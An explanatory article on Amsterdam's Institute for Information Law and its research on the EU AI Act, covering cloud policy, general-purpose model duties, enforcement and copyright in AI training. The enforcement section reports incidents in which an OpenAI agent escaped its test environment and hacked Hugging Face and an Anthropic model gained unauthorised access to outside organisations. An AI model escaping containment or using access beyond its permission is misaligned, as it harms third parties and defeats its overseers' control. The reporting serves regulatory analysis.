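# The Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam and the EU AI Act

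## The institute, its funding and the law it studies

The Institute for Information Law, known by its Dutch initials IViR, is a research institute in the law faculty of the University of Amsterdam. It began work in 1986, and the university's board formally established it by decree in 1989. IViR describes itself as the faculty's oldest research institute and one of the largest centres for information law in the world. Its researchers study how law should treat information technology. They have proposed and criticised rules that bear on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and on related laws about copyright, online platforms and consumers.

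IViR uses the term "information law" for all the law on the production, marketing, distribution and use of information, which brings together copyright, media law, privacy and the regulation of online platforms. It is not a traditional branch of law like contract or tax law. IViR explains in its mission statement that it groups these fields because issues that lawyers used to handle separately are connected or converging. An AI chatbot that answers questions about the news, for example, can involve all four. Its developer may have copied newspaper articles to train it (copyright), those articles name people (privacy), its answers affect what readers learn about politics (media law), and a search engine may offer it to millions of users (platform regulation).

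The institute also calls information law a "normative" concept, and its mission includes respect for fundamental rights and democratic freedoms. Much of the AI Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, with requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a product, but the institute's focus on rights leads its researchers to ask what the Act does for readers, consumers and job applicants.

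### Money, teaching and joint programmes

The university finances the institute's general research programme out of public funds, while the Dutch research council NWO and the EU give grants for specific projects. The institute also does commissioned research, usually for public bodies. IViR names the Dutch government, the Council of Europe, the European Parliament, the European Commission, the OECD and the World Intellectual Property Organization as clients. Private clients and non-governmental organisations occasionally commission work, and a separate foundation collects donations to support the institute.

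The institute starts a project only if it falls within its research programme, addresses a question of scientific value and could affect how the information society develops. It subscribes to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences' declaration of scientific independence and says it therefore does no consultancy. However, the institute itself decides how to distinguish a commissioned study from consultancy, and some of its clients make the laws that its researchers assess. The Commission drafts EU legislation, and the Parliament amends it and votes on it. A commissioned study can reach lawmakers more directly than a journal article can, but the client usually chooses the question.

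The institute's staff also teach in the law faculty, where they run a master's programme in information law.

Natali Helberger is the institute's most prominent voice on AI. She is Distinguished University Professor of Law and Digital Technology, a university-wide chair with a special focus on AI, and a member of the Royal Academy. She studies how algorithms affect the media and its role in a democracy, and the European Research Council funded her team's study of algorithmic news recommendations. Although the institute refuses consultancy, she has advised the European Commission, the European Parliament, the OECD, UNESCO and national regulators, and has chaired a Council of Europe expert committee on freedom of expression and digital technologies, according to her IViR staff profile, *Prof. dr. N. Helberger*. She and Nicholas Diakopoulos wrote a 2023 essay on ChatGPT and the draft AI Act.

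Much of this research takes place in programmes that the institute's lawyers share with other departments:

- Personalised Communication joined the institute with the communication scientists of ASCoR, the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, to study messages that senders tailor to individuals.
- Information, Communication and the Data Society (ICDS), its successor, has the same two partners at its core; Helberger founded it and leads it with Claes de Vreese of ASCoR, and it has structural funding from the university.
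- Human(e) AI is a university-wide research priority that Helberger has led since 2019 with de Vreese, Tobias Blanke and Sonja Smets.
- The AI, Media and Democracy Lab, which Helberger co-founded, works with media companies, civil-society partners and the city of Amsterdam.
- AlgoSoc is a consortium of several Dutch universities on public values in a society that relies on algorithms, and Helberger and other institute researchers take part in it.

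The partnership with ASCoR matters most for the work on AI. Communication scientists can run surveys and experiments on what people notice, believe or object to. Lawyers can then argue about rules with some evidence of how users behave.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It places most duties on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Deployers, who use the system professionally, have fewer duties. An employer that buys software for sorting CVs is a deployer, and the software company is the provider.

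How strict the rules are depends mainly on what a system is for. At the top are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or of camera footage to build facial recognition databases;
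- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- biometric categorisation that infers certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places;
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Several of the bans have conditions and exceptions. One example is the ban on sexual images, which lawmakers added through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider breaks it by marketing a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to generate such material, so accidental generation does not count.

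High-risk systems, the next category after banned systems, are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring exams, selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that other EU laws already regulate, or a safety component of one. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The provider must manage risks over the system's lifetime, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

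Article 50 sets transparency duties for certain kinds of AI system, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, but their duties are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work.

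The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems, so classification by intended purpose does not suit them well. The chapter therefore puts duties on the model's provider, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. Further duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from their capabilities.

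These rules start at different times, and in 2026 lawmakers moved several of the dates. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The next day, the Commission opened a consultation on transparency guidelines, which CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026) describes. The amending regulation, widely known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the rules for most high-risk systems would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

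| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, the prohibitions, AI literacy and the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; the deadline for generative systems already on the market before August to mark their output |
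| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In the recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards, which would tell providers how to comply, and to late preparations by national authorities. They say that the changes do not reduce the level of protection, but this is hard to reconcile with the transition rule for older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new start date falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk requirements for as long as its provider makes no significant changes to the design. Postponing the start date by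 sixteen months allows more systems to benefit from this rule.

The amending law also softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development.

### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

Like the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 can apply to AI systems. It regulates online intermediaries and puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers at the institute often compare the two laws because they deal with harm differently.

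Article 34 of the DSA requires the providers of these very large services to assess the systemic risks that arise from the services' design, functioning and use. They must do so at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. "Systemic risk" covers the spread of illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public security, and harm in connection with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being. Providers must examine their recommender algorithms, content moderation, advertising systems and use of data, among other things.

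Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. It might change its interface, adjust its recommendations or label manipulated images. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the Commission can impose fines.

The DSA duty can therefore cover a harm that nobody intended and that no single use of the service causes, such as a gradual narrowing of the news people see. The AI Act's high-risk class, by contrast, mostly depends on the purpose a provider declares. The DSA duty also has weaknesses, because the company makes the first assessment of its own risks and the duty applies only to services above the size threshold.

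### How the researchers take part in lawmaking

In November 2026 five researchers from the institute published a position paper on another EU proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission had put forward on 3 June. The paper shows how they work while a law can still be changed. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The AI Act has no rules on dependence on foreign cloud providers. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and introduce a common scale for how far a cloud service is free from foreign control.

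Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Kristina Irion, Anushka Mittal, Laurens Naudts and Charis Papaevangelou subtitled their paper *Not the Industrial Policy the EU Needs*. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) sets out their assessment in five areas. On leadership in cloud and AI, they find too much focus on growth and too little on fundamental rights, employment, local communities and the environment. They doubt that the Commission has explained why data centres should take priority over other demands for energy, water and land. They also assess public procurement, the scale of "Union assurance levels" and open-source software, support for which they consider limited and largely optional.

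Their most specific objection concerns procurement. The proposal has four assurance levels, and member states would assess which level each kind of public-sector activity needs. Many public services would fall under the lowest one. The researchers argue that authorities running those services could then set few additional requirements. A city that wanted to replace the American supplier of its ordinary office software might be unable to ask for a European one. Irion says the proposal "could even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative".

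The Commission expects only 10% of use cases to need the two highest levels, from which providers under non-EU control are generally excluded. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives the full estimate as 70% of use cases at level 1, 20% at level 2, 9% at level 3 and 1% at level 4. The Commission derived these figures from discussions with three public authorities, which is a small sample for a law covering the whole EU. It accepts that the large American companies generally already have suitable offers at level 1.

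Cost is a reason not to require every authority to meet higher sovereignty levels. The Commission estimates that moving only about 30% of a medium-sized municipality's systems to a sovereign cloud would cost between €4.7 million and €6 million over five years. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for its members, also records that several mostly non-EU stakeholders consider the proposal discriminatory. But cost does not explain why an authority that is willing to pay for a higher level should be kept at the lowest. Irion (2026) makes this point in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a separate report with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future. They warn that the framework could become a maximum for sovereignty requirements when it should be a minimum, and recommend that authorities be free to choose higher levels for activities that have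 no bearing on public order.

In April 2026, Ot van Daalen, a practising lawyer and researcher at the institute, asked whether looser rules would help Europe build its own AI models. His article, *Europa moet uit het AI-slop* ("Europe must get out of the AI slop"), appeared in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* (van Daalen, 2026). Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in his 2024 report on competitiveness that Europe needed more investment and fewer regulatory barriers. One of his examples was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He cited figures showing that European companies store up to 26% less data than comparable American ones. Van Daalen replies that such figures are meaningless unless one knows what data they cover, since old or duplicate data add little to the training of a model.

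He then looks at three changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier. They are part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal on data law that is separate from the AI Omnibus. The first is a new definition of personal data. The Commission presented it as a codification of existing case law, but Europe's data protection authorities thought it went further, and the member states soon struck it from their draft. The second is a clearer legal basis for AI training, which would largely confirm what those authorities had already accepted under conditions. In his view, only the third, an exception for sensitive data such as information about health or religion, would add something new.

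Van Daalen concludes from this that rules were perhaps never the real problem, and that Europe lacks "radical" industrial policy. He wants governments to invest heavily in open, public European models with fundamental rights built into the technology. His reasons are political as much as economic. He writes that Chinese chatbots give half-truths about Tiananmen Square, and that access to closed American models could end on a political whim in the United States. His reading of the three amendments supports only the narrower conclusion that this reform would change little, and leaves open whether a bolder one would change more. He also gives no estimate of what competitive public models would cost.

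Van Daalen and the position paper both argue that Europe needs an industrial policy and that the Commission has not found the right one, but their priorities differ. Van Daalen wants more computing power and high-quality data for European models, and could imagine even looser rules on training if developers had to make the resulting models freely available. The position paper cautions against the rush to build data centres and calls for environmental limits and local participation first. The institute's researchers are free to disagree because they publish under their own names and the institute has no single official line. In *Public consultation on the legislative proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act*, her response to the Commission's consultation before the proposal came out, Irion wrote that she was responding "in my capacity as an academic".

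## General-purpose AI models: the 2023 proposals and the rules now in force

Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules on general-purpose AI. The member states' governments added some to the text during 2022, and the Council adopted them in its negotiating position on 6 December, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2023, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the new articles did not solve the problem. Diakopoulos works on communication and computer science at Northwestern University in the United States.

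### The problem with intended purpose

Like the final Act, the draft mostly sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos gave two reasons why this does not suit generative AI. First, a generative system has no fixed purpose. The same chatbot can write film reviews, grade essays and judge CVs, and the customer chooses which. Second, it can spread very widely, because people need only ordinary communication skills to use it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within months of its release.

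The Council's draft applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". Helberger and Diakopoulos saw problems with both readings of that phrase. If the requirements applied only once someone put the system to a high-risk use, they would come too late, because any bias or unlawfully copied content in the training data would already have spread to many applications. If the possibility of such a use was enough, every generative system would be high-risk, which they thought could be over-regulation.

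Suppose an AI company sells access to a chatbot and excludes all high-risk uses in its instructions, but an employer uses it to judge CVs. The draft's Article 4b would normally have made the AI company meet high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in a separate implementing act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that the member states wanted this step so that they would have the final say on how the requirements would apply.

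Article 4c exempted an AI company that excluded high-risk uses of its model. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) explains that the exclusion had to be explicit, public and in good faith. An exempt company did not have to check its training data for bias against job applicants, but if it learned that an employer was using the model for hiring anyway, it had to take proportionate measures to stop this.

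The employer's position was harder to determine. Under the draft's Article 23a, an employer that turned a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool could take on a provider's responsibilities. It would then have been responsible for risk management, documentation and data checks for a model whose training data it had never seen. Helberger and Diakopoulos called the duties of users in this situation "entirely unclear". The rejected applicant had no duties and could complain to an authority.

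Helberger and Diakopoulos wrote that the opt-out left providers with incentives "potentially close to zero" to think about safety from the start. That claim is a little too strong, because they did not discuss the good-faith condition or the duty to stop known misuse. But neither rule would have made an honest provider examine its training data before selling the system.

### Three proposals from Amsterdam

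Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted general-purpose AI to have its own "general-risk" category, with duties written for it. Their main example was training data. The draft Act's data rules dealt with completeness, accuracy and bias, but a dataset can meet those standards even if its developer took every text without asking. They introduced the term "extraction fairness" for the legal and moral concerns about exploiting material on a large scale without its creators' knowledge, permission, acknowledgement or payment. They put ChatGPT's training data at 300 billion words.

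Helberger and Diakopoulos also proposed that providers of very large generative models regularly monitor and reduce systemic risks, as the DSA already required of very large platforms. The Parliament was then considering adding AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing to the high-risk list. They answered that nobody could yet know which risks would matter most. These might include factual mistakes, too much trust in a chatbot's legal advice, or regulators overwhelmed by the number of cases. The list is in an annex that is difficult to change, which makes it a poor place for such guesses. The DSA itself would not have covered most generative AI products, since they do not spread information to the public as platforms do, according to *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

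The remaining proposal was for regulators to check whether providers' contract terms were fair and adequate. When a system has no fixed purpose, the provider uses these terms to set what customers may do with it. OpenAI listed riskier uses, including therapy, finance and news, and set extra conditions for them. The provider of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited far more than the draft Act did. Helberger and Diakopoulos found such terms useful, but proposed the checks because they worried that a provider with more information and bargaining power would push liability onto its customers. Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) was more favourable to private rules, and suggested considering how licences that restrict harmful uses could work alongside regulation.

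### Regulating the model or its uses

Hacker and colleagues agreed that the Council's articles were bad but wanted to shift most of the duties the other way, to the companies that put a model to use. They gave the examples of a sportswear maker that has a model adapted to design clothes and a parent who asks a chatbot for a funny birthday invitation. Neither use is dangerous, yet the draft could have required the model's developer to manage every high-risk use anyone might think of. They considered this unnecessary and prohibitively expensive, and warned that it could harm competition. They also criticised the definition because it seemed to cover any simple image or speech recognition system.

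Their position was closer to Helberger's than this suggests. They proposed applying non-discrimination law to developers, so that bias could be tackled at its source, and extending the DSA's content moderation rules to generative models. In a later version of the paper, Hacker and colleagues called for minimum standards for all large generative models. The two papers still differed on who can best deal with a risk. A developer can correct a biased dataset once for everybody, but only the employer knows that it is using the model to judge CVs, and for which job.

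In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments took the argument about uses much further. According to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, a term then common for large models with many uses. Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could add them later if companies broke the code. The governments reasoned that the risks lie in how AI is applied, not in the technology, and the German digital minister added that Europe needed this approach to compete.

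The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies and thought the change could endanger the whole Act. The Commission responded with a weaker text that kept stricter duties for more powerful models. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The three governments got a code under Article 56, but it helps companies comply with binding duties and does not replace them.

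### What the final Act took over

The Act partly adopts the idea of a separate category. Its Chapter V covers every general-purpose model, whatever the provider writes in its instructions. The Council's draft had defined general-purpose AI by what the provider intended, but the final definition, which Gstrein and colleagues quote, requires "significant generality" in what the model can do. This also answers part of Hacker's objection about simple systems. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) gives the Commission's example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose however much computing power went into it.

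Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Companies that build the model into their own products must get enough information from the provider to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The summary helps inform creators about the use of their work, which is one element of extraction fairness, but Chapter V gives them no right to acknowledgement or payment. Article 53 also does not require providers to check training data for bias, although Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted them to work on data quality first.

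The category is also limited to the model itself. The Act still classifies the systems that companies build on it by risk, so the problem of the employer with the CVs remains. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk can become its provider. The original provider must normally supply information and technical help, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out an exception where that provider has "clearly specified" that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The 2022 opt-out therefore survives in a narrower form. The AI company must document its model in any case, but once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the employer could have all the duties of a high-risk provider and no right to the AI company's help under Article 25.

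Of the 2023 proposals, systemic-risk monitoring has the closest counterpart in the Act, though the Act's rules cover a different group of models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulating attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft and intrusion. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and can argue that its model is an exception. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) notes that the systemic risks include illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads at scale, one of the concerns raised in 2023.

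The DSA's threshold, however, is based on the number of users, while the AI Act's is based mainly on the computation used to train a model. Helberger and Diakopoulos were concerned about the scale of adoption, and a model trained with little computation can be very popular. The Commission can designate such a model, partly based on how many businesses and individuals use it, but it has to take the initiative. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), the extra duties apply to only a small number of the most capable models. Article 55 also does not require the annual independent audit that the DSA requires of very large platforms.

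The AI Act provides for almost no scrutiny of contract terms. Providers must tell companies that build on a model what its acceptable-use policy is, but no authority is responsible for judging whether the policy or the rest of the contract is fair. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, may draft voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The EU's general law on unfair contract terms protects consumers but not small businesses that buy access to a model.

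### Gaps in the duties of providers

The institute's most detailed criticism of the final rules came in November 2025. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Michael Veale of University College London and João Pedro Quintais of IViR examined providers' duties outside the systemic-risk rules. Veale and Quintais (2025) found that the Act contradicts itself, other laws and the documents meant to explain it. They warned that the scope of the rules could let companies avoid them, and named non-commercial models, open-source models and models that others have fine-tuned (trained further for a new purpose).

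The rules on market placement, open-source release and fine-tuning could each become a loophole. The duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which EU product law ties to commercial activity. A university that releases a model for free may therefore have no duties, even if companies later build products on it. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. For fine-tuning, the question is how much a company must change a model before it becomes a provider itself.

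The Commission answered some of these questions in guidelines of July 2025. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, the open-source exemption requires that the model's parameters are public and that nobody earns money from it. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the original training compute. MLex's *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple* notes that even then, the Act's preamble limits the company's duties to the modification.

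The one-third test helps the many small companies that adapt models. Without it, thousands of them might have to write documentation that few people would read. But the test can be very generous. If the original model took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, another company could use almost 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to retrain it and stay below the threshold. That is nearly thirty times the amount that normally marks a new model as general-purpose. On this point, the guidelines mostly support Veale and Quintais's concern about fine-tuning.

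Veale and Quintais also found "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code of Practice, some of which could create a legal risk for companies relying on it. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and Chambers' *Introduction* describes it as a voluntary guide to the duties on safety, transparency and copyright. Following the Code gives providers some certainty, because the Commission enforces the rules and accepts the Code as a way to show compliance. But the Code and the guidelines cannot change the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could hold providers to a stricter duty than either document sets out.

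### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

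On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company.

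Incidents at two American companies that summer were a harder test of the systemic-risk rules. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI supervision enters the phase of real enforcement"), reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

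The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission has nevertheless asked providers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of, so it evidently considers testing at least partly its concern. The incidents are also awkward for the governments that argued AI's risks lie in its applications, since the damage happened before any customer had used the models. It is also unclear whether monitoring modelled on the DSA would have helped, because such monitoring covers services the public already uses.

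By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to proceed to evaluations and fines where necessary, and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their own models. The enforcement steps known so far have been requests for information, which leave the Commission dependent on the companies' answers.

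### Inspection and trade agreements

In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Kristina Irion wrote *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, a study for the German consumer federation vzbv. It examines a clause in digital trade agreements that forbids governments to require access to, or transfer of, the source code of software owned by companies from the other country. The clause protects trade secrets and prevents a government from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of entering its market. Irion concluded that the clause would also restrict the EU's freedom to regulate AI, because supervisors may need to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it discriminates or deceives.

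Defenders of these clauses point to their exceptions. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom allows demands by courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting users' safety online. General exceptions for aims such as public safety and privacy also apply. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets regulators obtain code for a specific investigation if they keep it confidential. These exceptions largely meet the objection when an authority investigates a particular company. They are less helpful for routine checks of all providers, or for a law that gives access to independent researchers and consumer organisations. A government that relies on a general exception may also have to prove that its measure was necessary.

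The AI Act grants considerable powers of inspection despite such clauses. Gao lists the main ones for general-purpose models: Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it, expressly including its source code, and Article 93 lets it order corrective measures. For high-risk systems, Article 74 lets national authorities see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and documents have proved insufficient. Because these other methods must come first, the power should be easier to defend as necessary under a trade agreement.

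Source code may matter less for these models than for the software that trade negotiators had in mind. How a language model behaves depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the clauses do not make clear whether weights count as source code. An inspector can also learn a great deal by testing the model without reading its code, but this takes staff and computing power.

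## Copyright in AI training and in AI-assisted works

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but copyright law determines what they may copy. The main rules are in an EU directive adopted in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, Quintais (2025) examines how the two laws fit together. He distinguishes copyright questions about the works a developer uses for training, the resulting model, and the output people generate with it.

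### Training and the two mining exceptions

Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission, and training involves copying on a very large scale. A developer downloads web pages, stores and cleans them, and has the model process them. The 2019 directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Both exceptions require lawful access to the works.

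Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, including for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out. On the public web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. A newspaper can opt out, for example, by blocking AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. A company training a commercial chatbot must then leave the articles out or buy a licence, while a university with lawful access may still mine them for research.

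The German law professor Tim Dornis argues that training generative AI is not text and data mining. In his view, mining extracts information from works, while generative training also exploits the way authors express themselves, so that the model can produce works of the same kind. If he is right, developers need a licence for nearly everything they train on, whether or not the owner has opted out. Quintais finds this position "difficult to square with the EU legal provisions". The directive's definition of text and data mining is broad, and recital 105 of the AI Act describes mining as a technique for developing generative models and refers to both exceptions.

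Recital 105 is good evidence of what lawmakers thought in 2024 but weaker evidence of what the 2019 directive meant. Eleonora Rosati, whose view appears in IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), takes a middle position, accepting that the exceptions cover some but not all of the copying in AI development.

The broad reading gained support on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges on the case, concluded that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also rejected an objection based on the "three-step test", which bars exceptions that conflict with the normal exploitation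 of works or unreasonably harm their owners.

However, the judges do not have to follow Szpunar. He advised them not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the articles of Like Company, a Hungarian news site operator. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, adds that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The Court could therefore decide the case without settling the dispute with Dornis.

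Szpunar's reading of lawful access excludes obviously illegal sources, including shadow libraries, which distribute books and articles without permission (Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*). Balázs Bodó of IViR studied these libraries before AI companies' use of them became controversial. In a 2020 study of download records from Library Genesis, one of the largest, he and his colleagues found that richer regions used it most intensively.

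### What counts as an opt-out

The leading German case concerns LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for machine learning. Its best-known dataset consists mostly of links to web images, with descriptions, and developers of image generators such as Stable Diffusion have used its data. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures while preparing a dataset. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION. It treated LAION as a research organisation under Article 3, so an opt-out would have made no difference.

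The court added that a reservation in ordinary language in a website's terms could be a valid opt-out under Article 4. Quintais disagreed. The directive's preamble mentions terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means, and he infers that the terms themselves must be in a form machines can process. The Hamburg appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and found that the terms had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. That finding supports Quintais's conclusion for that period. It does not directly resolve Dornis's argument, because the case was about preparing a dataset, not training a model on it.

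According to Cornelißen, Szpunar would accept ordinary-language terms if current crawlers can reliably understand them. The same sentence on a website could then be too vague to bind a crawler in 2021 but bind one in 2026. This is sensible because language models can now read terms of use, but a developer would have to know what the technology could do on the day it collected each page.

Even a clear opt-out may not cover every copy of a work online. Quintais asks whether an opt-out applies to the work or only to a particular digital copy. If a photographer blocks crawlers on her own site, a magazine that licensed the same picture may still allow them on its site. Robots.txt cannot solve this problem because it applies to a website rather than to individual works. A common signal would at least make opting out easier, and Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect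 a shared robots.txt signal against AI training.

### The two duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a copyright policy that includes a way to identify and respect opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology, and a sufficiently detailed public summary of training content. Unlike the documentation duties, these two requirements also apply to all open-source models.

According to Quintais, it is unclear how much the first duty requires. A provider might have to achieve compliance, make reasonable efforts to comply, or merely have a policy on paper. He considers the last reading unsatisfactory. A provider that breaches the duty can be fined, but the breach is not in itself copyright infringement, and rights holders cannot sue under the AI Act.

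Szpunar points to the summary as a way for rights holders to check whether developers respected their opt-outs. This check is limited because the Act's preamble calls for a description of the main data collections, not a list of individual works. A photographer may learn that a company used a large web archive, but not whether her picture was in it or whether the company filtered it out.

Organisations that only compile datasets have neither duty. LAION and Common Crawl, which archives large parts of the web, must comply with the copyright directive when they copy works, but the AI Act's copyright duties apply to them only if they also provide a model. Quintais considers this a serious shortcoming, because these organisations are often the first to encounter opt-outs. The gap matters more for datasets that contain the text of web pages than for those that only link to images. A developer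 can train on the text without visiting the sites and seeing their current opt-outs, but has to download linked images itself and is then responsible for that copying.

### Models trained outside the EU

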